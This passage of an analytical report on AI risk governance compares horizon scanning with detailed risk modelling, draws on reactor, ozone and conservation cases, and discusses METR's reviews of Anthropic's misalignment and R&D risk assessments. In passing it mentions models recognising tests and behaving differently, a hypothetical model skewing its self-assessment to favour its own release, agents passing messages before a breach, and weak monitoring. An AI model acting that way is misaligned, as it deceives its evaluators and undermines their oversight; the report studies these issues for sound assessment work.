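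Supporters of depth and breadth can both cite this case. Close study of one pathway produced one of the most successful environmental treaties ever, but the people who studied it most closely missed its worst effect, which routine monitoring caught. I think it also matters that the treaty cut off chlorine at its source, because that dealt with a reaction nobody had known about in 1974. A safeguard against one particular harm, such as sunscreen, would not have protected plankton. Similarly, an AI company that stops thieves from copying its model prevents some harms that nobody has described, which a filter against one kind of request can't do.

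### How much of this applies to AI

The four surprises had different causes.

| Danger | Had anyone reported it beforehand? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor leak | Yes, in the 1975 study and after the 1977 incident | The regulator didn't change its priorities or warn the plants |
| New respiratory virus | Yes, on the official risk register | Planners assumed that it would kill very few people |
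| Losses spreading between banks | Partly, since economists had long studied bank runs | Supervisors had little responsibility for the system as a whole |
| Antarctic ozone hole | No | The models left out reactions on icy clouds |

Only the ozone hole was a novel risk. Somebody had already written down the other three, so a longer list would have done little about them. Addressing them required re-examining a low estimate or giving someone the duty to act on a warning.

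Four famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember disasters for what the planners missed. Suppose a field faces 100 possible disasters, and its planners prepare for 80 of them and prevent 95% of those, or 76. Of the 24 that still happen, the planners had prepared for four and not for the other 20, or 83%. Inquiries into most of the 24 would find that the planners had concentrated on the wrong scenarios, even though they had chosen well and prevented about three quarters of the disasters.

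Successes are harder to see than failures. No American reactor has melted down after a large pipe break. The emphasis on large breaks may have prevented this, or such breaks may be so rare that it would never have happened anyway. We can't tell which from the history of accidents, so that history can't show that planning for a few scenarios does worse than the alternatives.

Reactors may also be a poor analogy for AI. The essay *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* finds that the study has little relevance to AI, because the study dealt with one specialised subject that already worried many people and made a huge number of small predictions. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear technology changes too slowly to be a good model. It recommends borrowing from finance, where risks also move fast, and from cybersecurity, where somebody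 is trying to cause the harm. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, though they think its methods need significant adaptation because an AI model's possible failures are much harder to list than a reactor's.

These differences weaken the case for copying the remedy more than they weaken the warning. Reactor engineers had full drawings of a machine that stayed much the same for decades, and they still prepared for the wrong leak. Assessors of general-purpose AI know less about a system that changes every few months, so they should expect their first choice of scenarios to be worse than the engineers' was.

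Assigning responsibility for risks and tracking warnings are the easiest and cheapest practices to transfer. OpenAI's staff had seen agents passing messages weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, much as the NRC had known about the valve at Davis-Besse. AI Frontiers describes how financial firms make one named person responsible for each type of risk and have these people meet regularly to compare new threats. The office could ask AI companies to do the same, and to record every near miss, who received the warning, and what they did about it.

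## Whether horizon scanning finds risks early enough

The British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone hole because it had spent decades measuring ozone when hardly anyone worried about it. Horizon scanning is a deliberate search for such surprises. People who favour breadth rely on it heavily, so their case depends on its record of finding risks early enough.

### How a scan works

Suppose an analyst finds a small website where AI agents pay people to run errands. The site might close within a month, or it might give agents a way to act in the physical world that their developers never intended. Horizon scanners call an ambiguous early sign like this a weak signal. They collect many weak signals and pick out a few that deserve a closer look.

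A horizon scanner would put the website on a list. A forecaster would estimate how many errands agents will pay for in 2028. A scenario planner would imagine that an agent has hired ten people, none of whom knows about the others, to deliver the parts of a weapon, and ask what the police would do. Forecasters and scenario planners both need someone to have thought of the topic already. *Trouble on the horizon*, which deals with invasive species, says that researchers often misapply the term "horizon scanning" to near-term watch lists, and that surveys of hot topics aren't horizon scanning either. By that standard, the survey by Saeri and colleagues was not a scan, because its experts rated 24 risks that were already on a list.

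One of the longest-running scans covers nature conservation. William Sutherland of Cambridge University has led it every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the 17th round in detail.

They first limited the scope to new or little-known issues that could affect biodiversity in the next 5 to 10 years. The 26 participants then looked for issues through their own research and by asking an estimated 700 other people, and submitted 96. The organisers removed six about current shifts in funding and merged some duplicates, which left 88.

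Participants in such scans describe each issue in a short summary, and the summaries need to be about equally specific. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) warns that a very broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", typically scores higher than a narrow one because it includes many other issues. At the office, "AI agents in the economy" would probably score higher than the errand website, though it would give an analyst much less to investigate.

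The conservation participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Other scans also score likelihood. Each participant received the list in one of three orders, so that the same issues didn't always come last, when people were tired. The organisers converted the scores to ranks so that a generous scorer didn't count for more than a strict one, and they set aside three issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of.

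Each participant then looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. In September 2025 the group debated a shortlist of 35, scored them again, and published the 15 with the highest median ranks.

Selecting issues by median rank can exclude a new danger that only a few specialists understand. If five of the 26 participants rank it first and the other 21 rank it 25th, its median rank is 25th and it misses the final list. The discussion gives the five a chance to persuade the others. Participants could also ask the organisers to keep an issue ruled out in the first round, and one issue reached the workshop this way.

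The last step is to give the results to someone who can act on them. The conservation team publishes its list in a journal, and nobody has to respond. Horizon scans in health care often have a specific user, such as an agency that must decide which new treatments to assess.

The final list favors novel issues, so it is not a ranking of the biggest dangers. The 2026 list leaves out cuts to conservation funding because everyone in the field already knew about them. An AI scan with the same rules would leave out cyberattacks, so the office would still need another way to track familiar risks.

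### The record after ten years

*Ten Years On* looks back at the 15 topics from the first conservation scan, in 2009. The reviewers used the scientific literature and the news to judge how far each topic had developed.

| Effect by the time of the review | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

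Eleven of the 15 topics (73%) had at least a moderate effect, which is a good result for topics that few conservationists knew about in 2009. But with only 15 topics, the 95% range for the underlying success rate is wide, from about 48% to 89%. The reviewers were also assessing their own work. Literature and news coverage measure how much attention a topic got rather than how much harm or good it did.

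The biggest gap is that the review covers only the topics that made the final list. If half of the rejected topics had also become important, the scoring would have helped a little, but if 73% had, it would have done no better than choosing 15 topics at random. Checking the rejected topics would also show which important ones the scan had wrongly dropped, though not those that nobody had submitted.

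*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before these topics caught the public's attention.

Kemp and colleagues also looked back at the 2017 bioengineering scan, which had a mixed record on timing. It listed human genome editing as an issue for the next five years, and a researcher soon announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. It put "platform" technologies for pandemics, which let developers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease, more than ten years away. Covid-19 vaccines built on such platforms were in use about three years after the scan.

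The 2020 scan started with 83 issues from 38 participants and ended with 20. One was the use of machine learning to design proteins. The participants expected this to matter within five years and warned that it could help people make more lethal agents. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 transformed the prediction of protein structures six months after the scan was published. But the 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 one, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who takes part. The difference doesn't prove that either list was wrong, because half of the participants were new and the definition of bioengineering was wider.

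Spain's network of health technology agencies has a more practical measure of success. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's scan identified 338 new technologies, such as medical devices and diagnostic tests, between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the technologies from the main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the scan had identified all of them three years before they were assessed.

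Three years is useful notice for a hospital system. But the 31% measures only the share of the scan's finds that went on to matter. To know how much the scan missed, someone would have to count the technologies that received full assessments but had never been listed. The same network also carries out assessments, so appearing in the scan may have made a technology more likely to get one.

### Why accuracy is hard to score

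Most warnings in a good scan should come to nothing. Suppose a scanning office lists 20 possible dangers, each with a 10% chance of becoming serious. On average two will, and the other 18 will look like false alarms. There is a 12% chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) that none will become serious. If a first look at each danger costs $500,000 and early notice of a real one saves $30 million, the office spends $10 million to save $60 million on average, even though 90% of its warnings come to nothing.

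A warning can also look like a false alarm when people prevent the harm. Ten years ago, the conservation scan warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years. The warning was sensible and the harm didn't happen, but the scan deserves little credit, because the five countries with coasts around that ocean had already agreed in July 2015 to keep their fleets out. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether a scan changed what happened to an issue.

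Misses are even harder to count, because the people who run a scan don't know what they failed to list. They can search old lists for later surprises, but a vague entry can be made to match almost anything. For example, the conservation team led by Sutherland listed "artificial superintelligence" in 2016, but discussed it mainly in connection with software that identifies species and analyses recordings. Those uses don't require superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the entry counts as a prediction of today's AI.

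Scans are also difficult to compare. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how a team found, selected and ranked its topics.

Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the aim of scanning is preparedness, not accuracy. This is reasonable, but someone then needs to measure preparedness. *Ten Years On* began to do so by checking 12 conservation organisations, and found that their awareness of and involvement in most of the topics had grown since 2009. Some of that growth would have happened without the scan, since any conservation body would have heard of microplastics by 2019.

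### How far expectations of AI lagged

A list of dangers is more useful if the office also knows roughly how soon each could arrive. Even specialists have recently expected AI advances later than they happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
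| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
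| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it on both tests. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

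Todd gives two reasons for the early mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that scores on these tests tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount. If a score has gone from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 20% is more likely than one from 10% to 12%.

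Errors like these can use up all the notice that a scan provides. Suppose AI agents can reliably do tasks that take a person one hour, and a certain danger begins when they can do 16-hour tasks, four doublings away. The danger arrives in 28 months if task length doubles every seven months, but in 16 months if it doubles every four. A government that needs two years to pass a rule would be four months early in the first case and eight months late in the second.

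Todd's comparison covers one unusually fast period, and a few shared assumptions probably explain many of the errors. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The comparison shows that experts misjudged speed, but it can't show whether they overlooked whole kinds of danger, because all of its questions were about things people were already measuring.

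### Who scans for AI risks?

Some of the best-known AI foresight exercises of 2025 and 2026, including those run by RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology, were closer to scenario planning than to horizon scanning. Such exercises are good at exposing slow responses, but the organisers choose the danger in advance.

METR's warning about rogue deployments came from close study of one danger rather than from a scan, and it preceded the breach of Hugging Face by at most five months. The conservation scans gave about six years' notice of microplastics.

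Scans in other fields can pick up side effects that AI specialists might not think of. Three of the 15 issues in the 2026 conservation scan involve AI. One concerns digital twins, which are detailed computer simulations of real systems such as cities or the climate. Sutherland and colleagues worry that people who rely on them too much will neglect field observations. An AI company testing its latest model would be unlikely to notice this, but an office could find it by reading a journal article.

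The EU has a regulator for advanced AI but may have no one to do this reading. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code of Practice called for a foresight unit and wrote that scanning the frontier was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. They wanted the unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

A year later, the AI Office's small evaluation unit was about to begin enforcing the Act, which can't have left much time for looking ahead. The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Office a formal alert about a model, but the alert normally has to concern a concrete, identifiable risk. A strange website where AI agents hire people would not qualify until it posed such a risk, and by then most of the advance notice that scanning was supposed to provide would be gone.

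### Using AI to search and filter

An office with six analysts can't read everything, so AI tools can help. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) see uses for AI at every stage of a scan, but think people must set the scope and judge the results because both tasks depend on values as well as facts.

The most careful measurements come from a British health scanning centre. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to sort documents by their similarity to those an analyst has already marked as relevant. The analyst reads from the top of the list and marks more documents, and the tool sorts the rest again. They tested it on 16 sets of documents for which they already knew the analysts'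 choices, 12 from past health scans and four from other reviews.

With hindsight, an analyst could have found 95% of the relevant documents with about 65% less reading. But during a real scan, nobody knows when they have reached 95%. When Schmidt and colleagues added a cautious statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to 20%.

The tool did worst on the kind of signal that scanning is meant to find. In a set of 1,262 news articles about quantum technology, many of the relevant ones described distant and speculative uses in health care. The basic version saved almost no work on this set. Adding a language model's judgement raised the saving to 29%, and no longer counting the vague, distant articles as relevant raised it to 50%. Even with the language model, an analyst typically had to read 95% of the articles to find the last relevant one. The 5% that an analyst misses by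 stopping early may therefore include the most unusual signals.

Search tools can also favour topics that many people are already discussing. A second tool from the same centre collects news through Google and ranks each article mainly by how high Google placed it, then by how many of the analyst's searches returned it. If a small local paper ran an article about the errand website that used none of the usual terms, the article would rank near the bottom. But the tool keeps every article it retrieves, so an analyst could read a random sample of the low-ranked ones, much as the office could recheck some of the risks its screening rejected.

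Chatbots can have the same bias. In 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot for early signs of disease outbreaks, and it listed hospital visits for fever, social media posts, mosquito numbers and strange animal behaviour. Health agencies already watch for all of these. Copilot gave almost the same answer when asked for signs that an outbreak would spread further. Models have improved a lot since then, but asking them about "emerging risks" still tends to produce a summary of what people have published.

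The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submitted issues. Both received extra scrutiny at the workshop, and neither made the final 15. Two issues drawn at random from the shortlist of 35 would both have missed the final list 32% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about whether AI can suggest good topics.

AI also makes it easy to collect more candidates than anyone can judge. The Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes a project in which AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources found over 8,000 research gaps, which experts reduced to 127 questions. One person spending five minutes on each of 8,000 entries would need about four months to read them, so an office that automates its search should expect to spend more time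 on filtering.

### Noticing a risk and acting on it

The biodiversity project also estimated that existing and planned EU-funded research substantially addresses 27% of its 127 questions. Some of the questions may be too new for anyone to have funded, but older lists also contain neglected questions and unmet priorities. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identifies questions that experts considered highly relevant but that few review articles had covered in a decade. Watson (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years*, checked 27 priorities that international organisations set out in 1980. Most have been only partly achieved at best, and several problems have become worse. The clear exception is protected areas, which now cover far more of the world than the strategy envisaged.

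These studies suggest that people are worse at acting on risks than at noticing them, but they all start from lists of things that somebody had noticed, so they could not have found a failure to notice. The disasters in other fields are better evidence because they were selected for the harm they caused, whether or not anyone had noticed the risk. Most of them followed warnings of some kind, as the breach of Hugging Face did. I think people are worse at acting than at noticing for most risks, including most AI risks, though novel ones may be an exception.

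Scanning can still help, because an activity is easier to restrict before anyone depends on it. Countries were able to agree not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean partly because nobody was doing so, which meant no fleet had to give anything up. Similarly, a website where AI agents hire people would be easier to restrict with a few hundred users than with ten million, many of whom would need the income.

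The office could therefore assign a responsible person, a trigger and a deadline to every item its scan produces. For the errand website, one analyst might check the number of users every three months. If that number passed 10,000, the consumer regulator would have 60 days to decide whether the site must tell people when they are working for an AI agent, and to publish its reasons if it decided to do nothing.

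## How far detailed risk estimates can be trusted

A rule such as "restrict the model if the annual chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 100,000" relies on a risk estimate, which is harder to check than whether a website has passed 10,000 users. The case for depth depends on the assumption that detailed study improves such estimates, but detail also makes them look more precise even when they aren't.

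### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a company's analysts build a detailed model and put the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The overall chance has to allow for a mistake:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

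Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the analysis is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 100 if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw.

Refining the model further would barely lower the total risk. If the model's estimate fell to one in 10 million, the total would fall only from 11 to 10.1 in a million. Having another team check the work would lower the total to 6 in a million if the check halved the chance of a flaw.

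One in 1,000 is a low guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

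Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. The predicted yield of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, was wrong because of a flaw in the model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

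Their main example is particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. An analysis for one American accelerator put the risk from one such disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it estimated. The accelerator ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

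The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed. If this is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the total in the first example is only 1.1 in a million, and the analysts' estimate was nearly right. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it can't supply a reliable replacement. It also makes little difference to estimates of common harms. If a model gives a 10% chance that ransomware will shut a hospital this year, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw can change that by at most 0.1 percentage points.

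If an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, a mistake in it is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high, because almost every other possible probability is higher. This doesn't apply to estimates in general, which a mistake might just as easily make too high.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work would ever be enough. But a second argument helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the possible flaws then add almost nothing to the total risk. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued separately that any black holes it produced would evaporate, that any which didn't would keep an electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter, since otherwise similar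 black holes would already have destroyed stars that still exist.

Ord and colleagues thought this much stronger than a single argument, but not conclusive. One of the physicists was less cautious and spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

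### When splitting an estimate helps

AI risk models rarely produce such tiny numbers, but they have many ordinary errors, which splitting a pathway into steps can reduce. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of ten when they guess the annual harm from an attack in one go, but by a factor of two on each factor when they estimate five factors separately.

The error in the product then depends on whether the five errors tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between each pair of errors is *r*, the typical error in the product is a factor of 2<sup>√(5 + 20*r*)</sup>.

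| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 4.7 |
| 0.3 | Factor of 10 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 15 |
| 1 | Factor of 32 |

When errors are independent, some overestimates cancel some underestimates, and splitting the estimate into parts halves the typical error. When the correlation between errors reaches 0.3, splitting no longer helps, and above that the experts would have been more accurate if they had guessed the total directly.

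These mistakes are in the experts' estimates, so they remain even if the modellers correctly link steps that depend on the same AI ability. AI experts do seem to err in the same direction, as Todd's comparison of forecasts with outcomes showed.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that current data justify much added complexity. They worried that a very detailed model's results can change greatly when one poorly supported assumption changes, and that the detail hides this sensitivity. The reviewers of the 1975 reactor study had a similar complaint about its margins of error.

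### What benchmarks measure

According to Jackson and colleagues, the benchmarks behind many AI risk models are best at showing whether a capability exists, and much worse at showing how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. This gap can be wide. For example, in the thresholds Jackson and colleagues collected, Meta's safety framework links the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network to an AI model's ability to solve complex hacking-competition challenges as well as a professional. Unlike a real attack on such a network, a competition challenge has a known solution and no security team trying to remove the attacker.

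Scores can also misrepresent the capability itself. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or its developer may have trained it with the test in mind. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is more capable. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's assessment.

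Analysts can measure some of the uncertainty in a benchmark. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

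A model with a measured time horizon of 16 hours might really have a horizon anywhere between 7 and 37 hours. If a danger begins at 16-hour tasks and horizons double every four months, the estimated date when models reach it could be off by almost five months either way. The trend in horizons is much more reliable than their level, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people.

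### Too few outcomes to check against

Insurers can check a flood model against a century of flood records, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and waiting won't help much. Suppose one model estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first estimate and 60% under the second, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

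Smaller accidents are more common and offer more data, and Ord and colleagues recommend using them. If a model also predicts how often these accidents happen, researchers can check those predictions. But the records of cyberattacks are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that sources give widely different figures for damage. A modeller who predicted $20 million of harm might find one source that estimates $10 million and another that estimates $60 million. Jackson and colleagues also report that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit them.

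Modellers can at least run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. If the same step still contributes most to the harm when the number of attackers is doubled, a bad estimate of that number matters less when choosing which step to defend. Modellers can also test one part of a model on its own, for example with a trial of how much AI improves volunteers' phishing messages. A model can pass every internal check and still be wrong about the world, because its assumptions can be consistent with each other but false.

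### Human experts and simulated ones

Experts have to estimate the numbers that can't be derived from data. An expert is well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters get daily feedback on their calibration, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get none.

Detailed risk estimates differ so much that at least some of them must be badly wrong. In the forecasting tournaments mentioned earlier, the highest estimate was 35 times the lowest. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of human experts disagree enough about cyber risk to make even the human estimates an uncertain standard. General forecasters with good records may do as well as specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack. ForecastBench, which compares human and AI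 forecasters, has not yet covered such questions.

Murray and colleagues used AI-simulated experts for eight of their nine cyber models. Jackson and colleagues consider some of the evidence for this approach promising, because AI estimates have correlated strongly with human ones. But a strong correlation doesn't show that the AI estimates are accurate. If human experts put the chances of three risks at 2%, 4% and 8% and the AI model puts them at 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is perfect even though the AI's estimates are five times as high.

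They also describe research by Selby and colleagues, who found that AI models favoured subjects that were common in their training data and gave answers that varied from model to model. Asking a model to answer as an expert improved the results, but several experts simulated by one model are not independent sources. If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent experts would (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8)).

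A further problem arises when the simulated expert is the kind of system being assessed. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give answers that favour its own release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer can be useful for finding errors that a person can then confirm, but Claude's estimate of the probability that Claude is safe would be much less useful, because nobody can check it in the same way.

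### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers several threats. Its section on misalignment, in which an AI model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. This is close to claiming that A in the formula is true, which no analysis can fully establish about itself.

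Anthropic's Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

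Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a test is weak evidence if it usually gives the same answer whether the risk is high or low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a method gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. An answer of "low" then reduces the chance of a high risk only to 17%. If the method missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same answer would reduce the chance to under 3%.

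The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

In 2025, METR also cited limited capability as part of its reason for agreeing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. This reason weakens with each stronger model, so a risk rating that depends on it is weak evidence about the next model, even if the developer's methods stay the same.

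*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also shows how an estimate can depend on a false assumption. The company disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous uses, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then raised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above low. Checking whether the filters were working would have revealed the gap, but more detailed modelling of the weapons would not have.

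METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 version, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August version. The resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

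METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain despite their access to it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other experts can't check how METR weighed it.

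These reviews still offer some support for depth. METR could identify weak claims because Anthropic had written its claims down, as Google DeepMind had in its safety case.

### Several rough models

Jackson and colleagues argue that quantitative models can be useful without getting the size of a risk right. They expect the field to use several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Suppose three teams model the same cyberattacks and estimate how much harm three safeguards would prevent each year.

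| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $8 million | $60 million | $400 million |
| Malware detector prevents | $4 million | $27 million | $220 million |
| Email filter prevents | $1.6 million | $12 million | $60 million |
| Staff training prevents | $0.8 million | $3 million | $40 million |

The estimates of harm differ by a factor of 50, but all three teams rank the safeguards in the same order. This can easily happen because some errors change the estimates for every safeguard by the same factor. If Team A has counted only a tenth of the real attackers, all its figures are ten times too low and the detector still comes first. An error about a single step, such as how often malware escapes notice, could change the order because it doesn't affect every safeguard equally.

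Suppose each safeguard costs $5 million a year. An office that had already decided to buy one could choose the detector with some confidence, but the teams disagree about whether to buy one at all. The detector is worth its price according to Teams B and C but not according to Team A.

The teams' agreement is also weaker evidence if they all used the same benchmarks or consulted the same experts. When weather forecasters combine models, they give more weight to those with better records, but AI risk models have hardly any record. A simple average of the three estimates of harm is $156 million, which mostly reflects Team C's figure and matches no team's estimate. The office would learn more from seeing all three estimates and asking why they differ. If Team C's figure is so high because the team assumed that attackers need no human help, that assumption is worth testing.

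### Rankings and upper bounds

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Which of several equally expensive safeguards to buy | A ranking |
| Which pathway or uncertain number to study next | A ranking |
| Whether a safeguard is worth its price | A rough idea of the size of the harm |
| Whether to restrict an AI model | A lower bound above the legal limit |
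| Whether to declare an AI model safe enough | An upper bound below the limit |

Today's detailed risk models are most useful for their rankings and least useful for declaring an AI model safe, which is the decision companies and regulators most want them to support.

Ord and colleagues warn that choosing a pessimistic value for every input isn't enough to give an upper bound on a risk, because the result still assumes that the theory, model and calculations are right. To show how demanding a real upper bound would be, they use an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. An accident that destroyed the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed,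 the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

AI companies are much further from meeting such a standard. If an argument that a model can't cause human extinction has a 10% chance of being flawed, the same limit would require the risk of extinction if the argument is flawed to be below about 1.5 in a million. Given METR's reviews, 10% doesn't look especially pessimistic. Nobody has a method that could show that risk to be so low.

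The office can still use its detailed work better. Its budget allows twelve estimates for each of four pathways. It could have two teams build separate six-step models of the same pathway, with different experts and, where possible, different evidence, instead of having one team build a twelve-step model. Each model would have 15 pairs of estimates to check for links instead of 66. The office would also learn whether the teams disagreed about the best safeguard before it spent any money on one.

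## Which risks governance attends to, and whether attention is a fixed quantity

A second team can improve the estimate of a risk that someone has already chosen to study. Legislators, AI companies and government testers make most of the choices about which risks to study. Their critics often assume that attention is fixed, so that time spent on catastrophe reduces the time available for discrimination or fraud, and vice versa. Knowing where attention goes now helps to test that assumption.

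### Catastrophic risk in two state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so in January 2027. Both require large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term largely determines what the companies must examine.

AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

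- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
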